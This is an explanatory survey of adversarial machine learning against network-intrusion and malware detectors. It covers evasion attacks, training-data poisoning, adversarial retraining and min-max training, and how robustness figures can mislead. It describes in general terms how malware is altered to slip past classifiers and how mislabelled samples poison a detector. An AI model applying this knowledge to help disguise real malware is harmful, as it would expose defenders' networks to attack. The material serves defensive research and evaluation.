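# Adversarial retraining and test-time exposure to adversarial examples in intrusion and malware detection

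## What is an adversarial example for an intrusion or malware detector?

An intrusion detection system monitors a network or a computer for signs of attack, and a malware detector inspects programs to identify harmful ones. Both long relied on signatures, which are recorded patterns of known attacks. Signatures raise few false alarms, but *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari et al., 2024) explains that they miss attacks nobody has recorded yet and must be kept up to date. Machine learning can get around these problems by training a model on many labelled samples, malicious and benign, and then using it to classify new ones.

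An adversarial example for an intrusion or malware detector is a malicious sample altered so that the detector classifies it as benign, even though it still does harm. Researchers make such samples either to retrain a detector on them or to test how well a trained detector handles them.

### From traffic and programs to features

A learning algorithm needs each sample as a fixed list of numbers, its features. For network traffic, the usual sample is a flow, which is a sequence of packets between two endpoints that share the same addresses, port numbers and protocol. In *NetFlow Datasets for Machine Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2020), Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues converted four public collections of recorded traffic into flows with 12 features each. These include the addresses, ports and protocol codes, the number of bytes and packets sent in each direction, and the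 duration in milliseconds. *Towards a Standard Feature Set for Network Intrusion Detection System Datasets* (2021) extended the list to 43 features. A flow record shows how much data moved and for how long, but leaves out nearly everything the packets carried. Sarhan and colleagues labeled a flow as an attack if its addresses, ports and protocol matched an entry in the published list of attacks staged on the test network where the traffic originated.

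Windows programs yield far longer lists. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of 3.2 million files, represents each program as 2,568 numbers, computed without running it. Some count how often each byte value occurs, others record header fields or details of the digital signature, and others register 76 telltale strings. Its labels came from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. A file counted as benign if no product flagged it on a rescan at least 30 days after its first appearance, and as malicious if five or more unrelated products did. The collection excludes files that fit neither rule.

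Android malware detectors often use features whose value is either 0 or 1. *The Android Malware Handbook* (Han, Mandujano and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a feature that is 1 if an app calls a certain system function at least once and 0 otherwise. DREBIN, an Android detector that researchers often attack, combines many such features (permissions, web addresses, app components) in a linear model, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of the features an app has.

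A detector usually gives each new sample a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. The choice of threshold depends on how many false alarms are tolerable. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used a Windows classifier with a threshold of 0.871, chosen to keep false alarms below 0.1% of benign files. At that setting it flagged only 42.1% of the 44,607 unmodified malware files in one of their collections. Joyce and colleagues, using other data, allowed 1% false alarms and detected 94.48% of the malware. A high threshold also makes evasion easier, because a malicious file can pass with any score below 0.871, even a fairly high one.

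### Evasion and poisoning

These attacks are called evasion. In the taxonomy of the US standards institute, NIST (2025), evasion happens after deployment, when the attacker changes the sample but not the model. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker inserts or modifies training data so that the resulting model is faulty.

The same altered files can weaken or strengthen a detector trained on them, depending on their labels. Košťál and Jureček added altered malware to the training data of a new classifier. When these files were falsely labelled "benign" and made up 0.5% of the data, the share of other altered files that escaped detection rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. Performance on ordinary test files did not change, so a routine check would have missed the problem. When the added files were correctly labelled, fewer of the others escaped than before, apart from small fluctuations. Košťál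 and Jureček suspect that this classifier had overfitted to a narrow range of malware families, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other detectors. Correctly labelled files also helped on a more varied collection.

### Feature space and problem space

The feature space is the set of possible lists of numbers that a detector takes as input. The problem space is the set of real objects, such as programs and network traffic. For images the two are nearly the same, because the features are the pixels, so changing the numbers changes the picture. With software and traffic, a computer can easily compute the features from the object but generally can't reconstruct the object from its features, because many objects can share the same list and some lists match no real object.

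A small case from botnet detection (a botnet is a network of hijacked machines) makes this concrete. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, describe a detector whose features include the number of bytes, the number of connections and the number of bytes per connection. These obey a simple rule:

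total bytes = connections × bytes per connection

Ten connections averaging 500 bytes carry 5,000 bytes in total. An attack that treats these three numbers as independent might lower the total to 4,000 without changing the other two. The detector may well classify the result as benign, but no traffic could produce it.

This often happens with attacks borrowed from image recognition. When Dyrmishi and colleagues ran one of them, PGD, on botnet data, none of the altered samples satisfied the known constraints, while all the samples from *FENCE* (Chernikova and Oprea, 2019) did. FENCE changes dependent features together, and in one of Chernikova and Oprea's cases, adding 12 connections was enough to change the classification from malicious to benign. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that satisfying the constraints is only a minimum requirement, because the problem space is more restricted than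 the feature space.

What else must hold? Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four conditions for an attack on real objects:

- Available transformations: the attacker can make only certain changes automatically. In their own attack on Android malware they added code and never removed any, so as not to break the malicious function.
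- Preserved semantics: the altered program must still do what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so researchers check this with a set of tests.
- Plausibility: the result must pass for a normal app or file when a person inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the change must survive cleaning steps that involve no machine learning, such as the removal of dead code.

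An earlier Android attack shows why the last condition matters. It only added entries to the manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. The app kept working, but a filter for unused permissions could remove the additions.

Meeting these conditions can change features the attacker did not mean to change. Pierazzi and colleagues write the features of the real altered program as *x* + *δ* + *η*, where *x* is the original features, *δ* is the change the attacker wants, and *η* is the side effects. Adding a call to a system function, for instance, may also require parameters and imported code, which can switch on further features. In general the attacker cannot calculate *η* in advance, and it may raise or lower the detector's score. Pierazzi and colleagues also proved that an attack on the real object can exist only if an attack on its features exists under the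 matching constraints, but an attack on the features does not guarantee one on the real object. A high success rate in feature space therefore shows a weakness in the model, but not that anyone could build the malware or send the traffic.

Many studies work in feature space anyway, largely because it is faster. Dyrmishi and colleagues timed PGD, a feature-space attack, at 0.002 seconds per altered malware sample, compared with 45.3 seconds for AIMED, which edits the Windows file itself.

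### What the attacker knows and how attacks search

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the detector, including its architecture and training data. This is seldom realistic, and according to NIST the main reason to study it is to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit samples and observe the output. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, and might know which features the detector uses but not its parameters.

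A transfer attack doesn't require access to the target model. The attacker trains a substitute model, uses full knowledge of it to make adversarial examples, and tries them on the target. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) used one neural network as the substitute and 14 other intrusion detectors as targets, altering flow features rather than packets. Adversarial examples can transfer very poorly. Košťál and Jureček cite results in which AMG, a program that edits Windows malware, evaded the classifier it had trained against 53.84% of the time, a different classifier 11.41% of the time, and commercial antivirus products 2.31% of the time on average.

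The attacks fall into a few families. Several attacks use the gradient, which measures how much a slight change in each feature would increase the model's error.

| Family | Examples | How it searches |
|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient | Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) | Moves the features a single step in the direction that raises the model's error |
| Iterated gradient | Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) | Takes many such steps, and after each one brings the sample back within a permitted amount of change |
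| Optimisation-based | Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool | Looks for the smallest change that alters the verdict |
| Query-based | Zeroth Order Optimization (ZOO), HopSkipJump | Estimates a useful direction from the detector's scores or verdicts alone |
| Generative | Attacks with generative adversarial networks (GANs) | Trains a second network to produce benign-looking features or parts of files |
| Problem-space search | GAMMA, MAB-Malware, AIMED | Edits real files and learns from the detector's responses, with a genetic algorithm or reinforcement learning |

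The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) also appears often in studies of intrusion detection. It uses gradients too, but changes only the most influential features. Gradient attacks suit neural networks, but decision trees, which many practical detectors use, have no useful gradient. Researchers therefore commonly attack trees with examples crafted against another model or by querying the detector.

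### Measuring detection and evasion

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 clean samples, meaning samples that nobody has altered to fool it. The figures are invented:

| | Classified as malicious | Classified as benign |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 malicious samples | 900 (true positives) | 100 (false negatives) |
| 9,000 benign samples | 90 (false positives) | 8,910 (true negatives) |

Recall is the share of malicious samples that the detector catches, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign samples that it flags, 90 of 9,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of alarms that are justified, 900 of 990, or about 91%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

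F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

That comes to about 0.90 here. Plain accuracy is 98.1%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would still score 90% on this data. On a network with a million benign flows a day, a 1% false alarm rate would mean 10,000 false alarms a day.

If an attacker alters the 900 malicious samples that the detector caught, and the detector classifies 360 of the altered versions as benign, the attack success rate is 360 of 900, or 40%. Robust accuracy, the share of altered samples that the detector still classifies correctly, is 60%. With only two classes, the two rates always add up to 100%. When researchers calculate these rates, they count every altered sample as an adversarial example, including those that fail to fool the detector.

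An attack's measured success rate depends on which samples it starts from. If they include malware the detector already missed, the rate also includes the detector's ordinary errors. Košťál and Jureček's classifier missed 92.5% of all the altered malware files in the collection, but it had already missed 57.9% of the originals. Of the files it detected at first, 98.4% escaped after alteration.

### Two meanings of generalisation

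Researchers say a detector "generalises" when it copes with attacks absent from its training, as when a model trained on FGSM examples also withstands PGD or a genetic search. They use the same word when a detector works on new clean data, such as next month's programs or another company's traffic, but success in one sense is not evidence of success in the other.

In EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues trained a classifier on files from 52 consecutive weeks and tested it on files from the following 12 weeks. The area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.997. This fell to 0.899 on 2,709 files from malware families that were absent from the training data. Part of the drop may be due to the proportion of malware in the test, because precision falls as malware becomes rarer. This test had about 112 benign files for every malicious one, while the main test had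 equal numbers. Joyce and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the classifier has little trouble with new versions of known families but does have trouble with new families.

They also set aside 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal had missed at first. The classifier scored 0.57 on a mix of these files and benign files from the main test. No researcher had altered the malicious files to fool this model, so by the usual definition they are clean data. But some may have escaped detection because someone deliberately disguised them, and in the wild it is not always easy to tell a new sample from an adversarial one.

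## What does retraining change that test-time exposure leaves alone?

A trained detector uses its parameters, the numbers a learning algorithm has fitted to the training data, to turn a list of features into a verdict. In a linear model these are the weights and the threshold, and in a decision tree they include the values at which each branch splits. Retraining on adversarial examples changes the parameters, so the detector's verdict may change on any sample, including clean ones. Test-time exposure leaves the parameters as they were. The tester runs the trained detector on a set of adversarial examples and counts how many it catches, and the detector would give the same verdicts if it classified those examples again.

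Some test-time defences also leave the model's parameters unchanged. *Evasion of IoT Malware Detection via Dummy Code Injection* (2026) compared two defences for detectors that recognise malware on small connected devices from their power consumption. The first retrained the models on power traces of altered malware, with the same architectures and settings as before, and lowered the attack success rate for every model. The second added noise to the inputs of already trained models to disrupt the attacker's changes. Noise can change how a model classifies a sample, but only by changing the sample's features.

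### An example with two features

Suppose a detector uses two features, *u* and *v*. Malware needs *u* to work, so an attacker can't easily change it, but can lower *v* by 0.5 without breaking the malware. The training data are the first four rows of the table, two benign samples and two malicious ones. All figures are invented.

| Sample | (*u*, *v*) | Detector A: *u* + 3*v*, flags above 2.0 | Detector B: 2*u* + *v*, flags above 1.2 |
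|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.5, passes | 0.5, passes |
| Benign | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.9, passes | 0.8, passes |
| Malicious | (0.6, 0.9) | 3.3, flagged | 2.1, flagged |
| Malicious | (0.7, 0.8) | 3.1, flagged | 2.2, flagged |
| Malicious, *v* lowered | (0.6, 0.4) | 1.8, missed | 1.6, flagged |
| Malicious, *v* lowered | (0.7, 0.3) | 1.6, missed | 1.7, flagged |
| Malicious, *u* and *v* lowered | (0.3, 0.4) | 1.5, missed | 1.0, missed |
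| Malicious, *u* and *v* lowered | (0.4, 0.3) | 1.3, missed | 1.1, missed |
| New benign sample | (0.5, 0.3) | 1.4, passes | 1.3, false alarm |

Detector A is trained on the four clean samples and flags any sample with *u* + 3*v* above 2.0. Giving *v* more weight is reasonable because it separates the two classes more widely than *u* does. But lowering *v* by 0.5 reduces A's score by 1.5, and the two malicious samples exceeded the threshold by only 1.3 and 1.1. A therefore misses both altered versions, an attack success rate of 100%. Repeating the test does not change A's weights or threshold.

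The defender adds the two altered samples to the training data, labelled malicious, and retrains. Relying so heavily on *v* no longer works well, because two of the malicious samples now have values of *v* close to the benign ones. Detector B is one rule that fits all six samples. Lowering *v* by 0.5 reduces its score by only 0.5, and it catches both the original attacks and the altered ones.

An attacker who can also lower *u* by 0.3 still gets past B, because the two changes together lower the score by 1.1. B also raises a false alarm on a new benign sample that A passes, because the sample's *u* is fairly high and B gives *u* more weight. With so few points, lowering A's threshold to 1.5 would also have caught the samples with lowered *v*, without the false alarm. But real data usually include benign samples that score close to the threshold, and a lower threshold would flag some of them.

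### Four combinations of training and test data

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested Windows malware detection with all four combinations of training data (clean, or clean mixed with adversarial samples) and test data (clean or adversarial). They trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on part of a collection of 17,584 files, half of them malicious. They then altered 1,500 malicious files with AIMED, which edits the files themselves, and retrained the forest with the altered files included.

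| | Clean test data | Adversarial test data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean training data** | Ordinary performance before hardening: 90.60% | Weakness of the detector as it stands: 76.25% |
| **Clean and adversarial training data** | Ordinary performance after hardening: 91.20% | Robustness after hardening: 95.24% |

The upper right cell shows the original detector's accuracy when it is exposed to adversarial examples at test time. The difference between the rows is the effect of retraining, which here raised robust accuracy by 18.99 percentage points and accuracy on clean files by 0.60 points.

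The columns are harder to compare because the clean figures cover benign and malicious files, whereas the adversarial figures cover only malware that the detector had caught before AIMED altered it. Accuracy on those files was 100% by definition before the attack. The attack therefore lowered the original forest's accuracy by 23.75 points, rather than the 14.35-point difference between the two cells in the upper row. It lowered the retrained forest's accuracy by 4.76 points. Each forest was tested on malware that it had itself detected, so the starting files may differ slightly between the two.

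If a study leaves out one of the cells, the others are easy to misread. Dyrmishi and colleagues also hardened detectors for three botnets, and all three then caught every adversarial example made with FENCE, an attack that respects the constraints on traffic features. Before hardening, they had caught 0%, 70.84% and 84.85%, so the same final score reflected very different gains. Leaving out the clean column is worse, because a detector that flags everything has a robust accuracy of 100%, and only benign samples show that it is useless. Plain accuracy can also hide a rise in false alarms, so the clean column should include the false-alarm rate too.

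The result in the lower right cell also depends on which detector the attacker targeted. In the two-feature example, the attacker aimed the samples with lowered *v* at A, so B's success on them is weak evidence of how well it would handle samples aimed at B.

Changing a detector's parameters is not enough to protect it from adversarial examples, because the data used for retraining also matter. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) show this in *REPLICANT*, using an attack of the same name that learns by trial and error which pieces of code from harmless Android apps to transplant into a malicious one. Against detectors that were never updated, the white-box version succeeded 99.9% of the time, averaged over the test period. Monthly updates with 400 newly labelled apps, none of them adversarial, lowered this only to 98.2%, although they greatly improved detection of ordinary malware.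 Hardening on adversarial examples lowered it to 0.1%. The attack followed a fixed policy that it had learned earlier, so the 0.1% figure does not cover an attacker who learns afresh against the hardened detectors.

### Ordinary training and adversarial retraining

All the training procedures rest on a loss function, *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*). It measures how wrong a detector with parameters *θ* is about a sample with features *x* and true label *y*. Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest total loss on the clean data *D*:

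*θ*(clean) = the *θ* that minimises Σ *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*), summed over all (*x*, *y*) in *D*

Adversarial retraining adds three steps:

1. Run an attack on malicious samples from *D*, using the trained detector or a substitute for it, and collect the altered samples with their labels as *D*(adv).
2. Join the two sets: *D*\* = *D* ∪ *D*(adv).
3. Train again on the joined set: *θ*(retrained) = the *θ* that minimises Σ *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*), summed over all (*x*, *y*) in *D*\*.

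The procedure changes only the data, so it works with any learning algorithm, including decision trees and random forests. Dyrmishi and colleagues list this as one of its advantages. But the defender makes *D*(adv) only once, so it reflects the weak points of whichever model the attack used. *D*(adv) also contains only malware, so adding it to *D* raises the proportion of malicious samples. Unless the defender corrects for this, the higher proportion can by itself make a detector flag more samples.

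In an earlier Android study, *Can Machine Learning Model with Static Features be Fooled*, Taheri, Javidan and colleagues (2019) studied test-time exposure and then retraining. They altered malware by switching on features typical of benign apps, added the altered samples to the test data and measured how many evaded the classifiers. As a defence, they trained a new random forest on a random 60% of the altered samples and 60% of the original data. A random split puts samples from the same attack in both the training and test sets, so the test measures robustness to further samples from that attack.

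### Adversarial fine-tuning

Neural networks usually learn in epochs, each of which is one pass through the training data. In the definition that Dyrmishi and colleagues give, fine-tuning divides the epochs into two stages:

*e* = *e*′ + *e*″

The network trains for *e*′ epochs on clean data and then for *e*″ epochs on adversarial examples only. In experiments with a text classifier, *e*′ was 1 and *e*″ was 4. Unlike retraining, fine-tuning starts from the parameters learned in the clean stage, and it takes less computation than generating new adversarial examples throughout training.

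The second stage needs an adjustment for malware. In text classification, an attacker may want to disguise either class, so the adversarial examples carry both labels. Adversarial malware examples are all labelled malicious, and a network trained only on these examples for several epochs can lower its loss by classifying everything as malicious. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, avoided this by mixing benign apps into the adversarial batches in the same proportion as in the original training. They call their method re-training, but it trains the existing network for one more epoch, so it is closer to fine-tuning.

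Grosse and colleagues' results, among the earliest for malware, were modest. One network, trained on batches with 30% malware, missed 73% of the malware it had previously caught once that malware was altered. After an epoch of training with 100 adversarial examples, it missed 67%. With 250, the rate rose again, to as much as 79%. They made only one set of examples for each network, and they note that ideally the procedure would continue, with new examples made against each new network.

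### Min-max adversarial training

Min-max adversarial training builds this repetition into the learning itself. Its objective is:

min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) in *D* of [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

The inner maximization represents the attacker, searching the set *S* of permitted changes for the *δ* that most raises the loss on each sample under the current parameters *θ*. The outer minimization represents the defender, who adjusts *θ* to lower the loss on these worst cases. The search repeats after each adjustment because the worst change may have changed.

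In the two-feature example, suppose the attacker can lower *v* by 0.5 or *u* by 0.3, but not both. Against detector A, lowering *v* takes 1.5 off the score and lowering *u* only 0.3, so *v* is the better target. Against B, lowering *v* takes off 0.5 and lowering *u* takes off 0.6, so the worst case is now a lowered *u*. A single round of retraining on examples made against A would include only samples with lowered *v*, whereas min-max training would start producing samples with lowered *u* once the weights had shifted far enough. B happens to catch those samples too, but by a smaller margin.

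For images, *S* usually contains all sufficiently small changes to the pixels. For malware, McFadden and colleagues replace *S* with a set Δ(*x*), which typically contains the altered versions of sample *x* that still do what the original did. No smooth path connects these versions, and no practical search is guaranteed to find the worst one. In practice, the inner maximum is therefore the worst version that a particular attack can find in the time allowed.

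Other departures from the formula are deliberate. When Dyrmishi and colleagues hardened their botnet detectors, they ran the attack for 5 steps per example during training and 100 during testing. They also stopped PGD, the gradient attack, as soon as the detector's classification changed. Stopping early produces milder examples than the worst case, to protect performance on clean data.

The defender chooses the size of *S*. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), the training procedure generated new adversarial examples for every mini-batch, the small group of samples used for each parameter update. The attack could change up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes of a file, and each altered file was added to the batch with its true label, alongside the clean files. Training improved robustness when the attacker changed few bytes, but examples with more changed bytes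 still evaded detection. Accuracy on clean files fell from 99% without adversarial examples to 97% when training allowed 10 changed bytes and below 90% when it allowed 15.

Retraining in rounds lies between a single retraining and the min-max procedure. McFadden and colleagues used 15 rounds. In each they trained a new attack against the current detector, collected every distinct adversarial example that it produced while learning, added these to the training data and retrained. If *A*(*θ*) stands for the examples found against a detector with parameters *θ*, round *k* does this:

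*D*(*k* + 1) = *D*(*k*) ∪ *A*(*θ*(*k*)), then train *θ*(*k* + 1) on *D*(*k* + 1)

Examples from earlier rounds stay in the training data, so the detector must keep handling old attacks while it adapts to new ones. When the attack was given a fixed amount of training, the supply of new examples collapsed after five rounds because the detectors had become harder to evade, so McFadden and colleagues doubled the attack's training every five rounds.

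Researchers use the term "adversarial training" inconsistently. Dyrmishi and colleagues reserve it for procedures that keep generating adversarial examples and mixing them into the training data, while Taheri and colleagues use it for a single round of retraining. To know what a study did, readers have to check when it ran the attack and against which version of the detector.

### The label of an adversarial example

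Every sample in the training data needs a label, and the simplest choice for altered malware is "malicious", since it still does harm. Grosse and colleagues used this label, as did the study of the production system. The detector keeps its two classes, and training on the altered samples moves the boundary between them so that the malicious class covers more of the variants an attacker can produce. Labeling the same samples "benign" would poison the training data, as Košťál and Jureček demonstrated.

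Retraining can instead add a third class for adversarial examples. Alatawi counted altered attack flows as attacks when testing the original intrusion detectors, but retrained the detectors to distinguish "normal", "attack" and "adversarial". The training set then contained 4,147,289 normal flows, 923,518 attacks and 820,903 adversarial flows. One advantage of the third class is that a further model can identify how the adversarial flows were altered. Alatawi's model did this with an accuracy of 0.97, but it only had to choose among the eight methods it was trained on.

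This high accuracy may also indicate a weakness. If each attack program leaves such recognisable traces, a detector can learn the traces and little else, and it may fail to classify altered traffic without them as adversarial. Using three classes also makes samples from real use harder to label. In the laboratory, researchers know which samples they altered. An analyst examining a suspicious file can often establish that it is malicious, but may be unable to tell whether someone changed it to fool a detector.

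A third class also complicates the measurements. Suppose a detector puts 80 of 100 adversarial flows in the adversarial class, 15 in the attack class and 5 in the normal class (again, invented figures). Alatawi counts only the last group as successful evasion, so the attack success rate is 5%. Robust accuracy, the share in the correct class, is 80%, although 95 of the 100 flows would raise an alarm. The two rates therefore no longer add up to 100%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the recall for each class, changes meaning too, because random guessing scores one half on average with two classes and one third with three. The attack success rate is thus the safer figure to compare before and after this kind of retraining.

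### When exposure in use changes a detector

Papers often use the word "exposure" for training, which causes some confusion. Alatawi writes that adversarial training "exposes" a detector to clean and adversarial samples, and McFadden and colleagues say the same of the variants they add to the training data. In both cases, the detector's parameters change. Taheri and colleagues use another confusing term, "poison data", for their adversarial examples, even when these appear only in the test set and cannot affect the model.

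A detector in daily use may process thousands of adversarial examples without any change to its parameters. For those to change, someone has to select the samples, label them correctly and include them in an update. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, simulated such updates with Android apps published from 2021 to 2024. They trained each detector on the apps from 2021, then updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps. For most detectors, these were the apps the detector was least certain about. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector and added code from benign apps to malicious ones.

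In one version of the experiment, the monthly updates left out the altered apps, so the detectors learned only from clean data. In another, every malicious app was altered, and those selected for labelling went into the updates as malware. The table gives the results for five of the detectors, in percent.

| Detector | Attack success, altered apps kept out of updates | Attack success, altered apps in updates | F1 with no attacker | F1 with altered apps in updates |
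|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (linear) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.5 | 0.0 |
| Random forest | 100.0 | 79.6 | 38.3 | 7.5 |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 100.0 | 55.4 | 37.5 | 17.4 |
| RAMDA (neural network) | 64.4 | 36.2 | 36.3 | 25.2 |
| DRMD (reinforcement learning) | 100.0 | 26.0 | 43.6 | 32.3 |

Retraining on the altered apps made a large difference to DRMD and none to DREBIN, although both use the same features. So correct labels and regular updates are necessary for a detector to learn from attacks, but may not be sufficient. The comparison is not exact, because Herzog and colleagues averaged the success rate by month in the first version and pooled all months in the second. Some detectors caught only a few malicious apps a month under attack, which makes their success rates less reliable. Learning from altered apps does not explain the whole fall in F1, because F1 under attack also reflects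 the malware that got through.

An attacker can also exploit the way apps are selected for labelling. An app altered just enough to pass usually lies close to the threshold, where the detector is uncertain, so it has a good chance of reaching the analyst. Herzog and colleagues therefore also tested an attacker who keeps adding code until the detector is confident enough in its verdict that the app should escape labelling. This raised the attacker's success rate against HCC, another neural network, from 82.9% to 90.9%, but slightly lowered it against DRMD and DeepDrebin, to 20.7% and 49.5%.

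## What does adding adversarial samples to the test set measure?

Suppose a finished detector flags 90% of a set of adversarial examples. The 10% it misses show that it has a weakness. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the detector is safe, because the attack used to produce the set covers only some of the changes an attacker could make.

### Why the score is an upper bound

Let Δ(*x*) be all the altered versions of a malicious sample *x* that an attacker could produce. A detector is robust on *x* only if it flags every one of them, and its worst-case robust accuracy, *R*(worst), is the share of samples on which it is robust. A fixed test set usually holds one version of each sample, the one that some attack *a* arrived at. A detector that flags every version must flag that one too, but it may flag that one and miss others. If *R*(*a*) is the robust accuracy measured on the set, then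 for the same samples:

*R*(worst) ≤ *R*(*a*)

A stronger attack may find failures missing from the test set and bring *R*(*a*) closer to *R*(worst). Researchers settle for this bound because checking every permitted change is computationally intractable in general, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains for image classifiers. The bound is guaranteed only if every version in the test set belongs to Δ(*x*). If the attack made changes that no real attacker could make, *R*(*a*) may be lower than *R*(worst).

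The gap between the two sides can be large. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, trained four intrusion detectors on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection of recorded traffic, and set each detector's threshold to allow 1% false alarms. Zaro then altered attack flows and ran the unchanged detectors on them. The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, mainly those that depend on what the attacker's own machine sends. A budget of 0.2 let a typical feature roughly double, and a budget of 0.5 let it change fivefold. The table shows the share of altered flows that one of the detectors, a convolutional neural network, still flagged.

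| Attack | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 99.9% | 96.7% |
| PGD made against another network | 99.7% | 75.8% |
| PGD with full knowledge of the detector | 97.0% | 22.0% |
| SimBA, a search guided by the detector's scores | 90.9% | 18.7% |

Within each column, all four attacks had the same budget and started from the same kind of traffic, and any of the four results could appear in a paper as the detector's robust accuracy. (SimBA is slow, so Zaro ran it on a smaller sample of flows, and the last two rows are not exactly comparable.)

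Reporting a separate score for each of several attacks still overstates robustness. If one attack fools a detector on samples 1 to 30 of 100, and another on samples 21 to 50, robust accuracy is 70% under each, but an attacker who can use either succeeds on 50 samples. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) recommended counting the strongest attack on each example for this reason. In an image study, *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021), three hardened classifiers had accuracies of 0.62 to 0.63 under a standard PGD attack. When an image counted as correct only if the classifier recognised all 660 altered versions of it, accuracy fell to almost zero, and the method that had looked best came last.

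For some models, a solver can also give a lower bound on worst-case detection. Zaro used one for two of the detectors, a random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees. Zaro wrote the search for an evasion as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem that a solver can often settle exactly. A flow is certified if the solver proves that no permitted change takes its score below the threshold. At a budget of 0.5, worst-case detection was between 98.8% and 99.3% for the forest and between 99.3% and 99.7% for XGBoost. These are ranges because the solver left some flows undecided. The lower bounds show that the high scores don't come from a weak attack, but they cover only the sampled flows and the changes that Zaro permitted.

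Robust accuracy considers the worst-case change to each sample, but it is still an average over samples. As *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out, a robust accuracy of 90% doesn't show which samples are easiest to disguise or how small a change is enough to disguise them.

### How the mix changes a pooled score

Many studies add adversarial examples to the clean test set and report one score for everything. Take a test set with *N* malicious samples, of which a share *p* are adversarial. The detector catches (1 − *p*)*N* × clean recall of the unaltered ones and *pN* × adversarial recall of the others. Dividing by *N* gives:

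pooled recall = (1 − *p*) × clean recall + *p* × adversarial recall

The tester chooses *p*, and the score moves with it. Here are two invented detectors:

| Share of adversarial samples, *p* | Detector X: clean recall 0.95, adversarial recall 0.40 | Detector Y: clean recall 0.90, adversarial recall 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| 10% | 0.895 | 0.870 |
| 50% | 0.675 | 0.750 |
| 100% | 0.400 | 0.600 |

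X looks fairly sound when *p* is 10% and poor when *p* is 50%, although the detector is the same. X beats Y when *p* is below 20% and loses to it above that, so a tester can reverse the ranking by changing *p* alone.

Alatawi's comparison of 15 intrusion detectors shows the effect in real data. The test set contained 230,879 ordinary attack flows and 205,224 adversarial ones, so *p* was 0.47. Before hardening, the detectors' average recall was 0.87 on clean attacks and 0.67 on the combined set, an apparent drop of 0.20. But the average attack success rate was 0.56, so recall on the adversarial flows alone was 0.44, and the real drop was 0.43. The formula gives 0.53 × 0.87 + 0.47 × 0.44 = 0.67, which matches the published recall on the combined set. If *p* had been 0.10, the same detectors would have scored 0.83. Alatawi's abstract gives the average success rate before hardening as 0.41, but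 by the formula that would imply a recall of about 0.74 on the combined set, so 0.56 is the rate consistent with the published recall.

Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, can even rise when a model misses a larger share of attacks. For one of Alatawi's linear models, adding the adversarial flows to the test set lowered recall from 0.82 to 0.73 but raised macro F1 from 0.76 to 0.77. Adding malicious samples increases the number of correct alarms while the number of false alarms stays the same, so precision can rise. Calculated from the published figures, the model's precision on attacks rose from about 0.53 to about 0.66, which outweighed the drop in recall. Alatawi's Robustness Index, which combines balanced accuracy, macro F1 and attack success rate, has the same problem because the first two are computed on the pooled test set.

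Studies therefore have to report clean and adversarial scores separately. Benign samples need no adversarial version, because an attacker has no reason to disguise harmless traffic. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) applies this reasoning to networks inside cars. The attack leaves false alarms unchanged, so the study mainly reports recall under attack. Studies must still report the false-alarm rate, because any detector that flags anything has 100% precision on malicious samples alone. Even with equal numbers of benign and malicious samples, a detector that flags everything has an F1 of 0.67. Atif and Ali (2026) report a less extreme case in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*. When they moved a detector based on the language model RoBERTa to another network, its F1 was moderate, but it flagged 78% of the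 benign flows.

### Stored examples and an attacker who reacts

A set of stored adversarial examples represents an attacker who makes one attempt per sample and learns nothing from the result. Real attackers may be able to try again. The attack experiments in *REPLICANT* compare these two kinds of attacker.

McFadden and colleagues used seven Android malware detectors (two linear models, a random forest and four neural networks) and three feature spaces of 379, 10,000 and 11,912 features. They trained the detectors on apps from 2021 or 2022. Each experiment paired a surrogate detector, used to develop the attack, with a target detector. Varying the architecture, feature space and training period of both detectors gave 7² × 3² × 2² = 1,764 pairings, and the surrogate and target were never trained on the same training set. The test malware came from the year after the target's training period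 and included only samples that all seven detectors had caught, so ordinary errors don't inflate the results.

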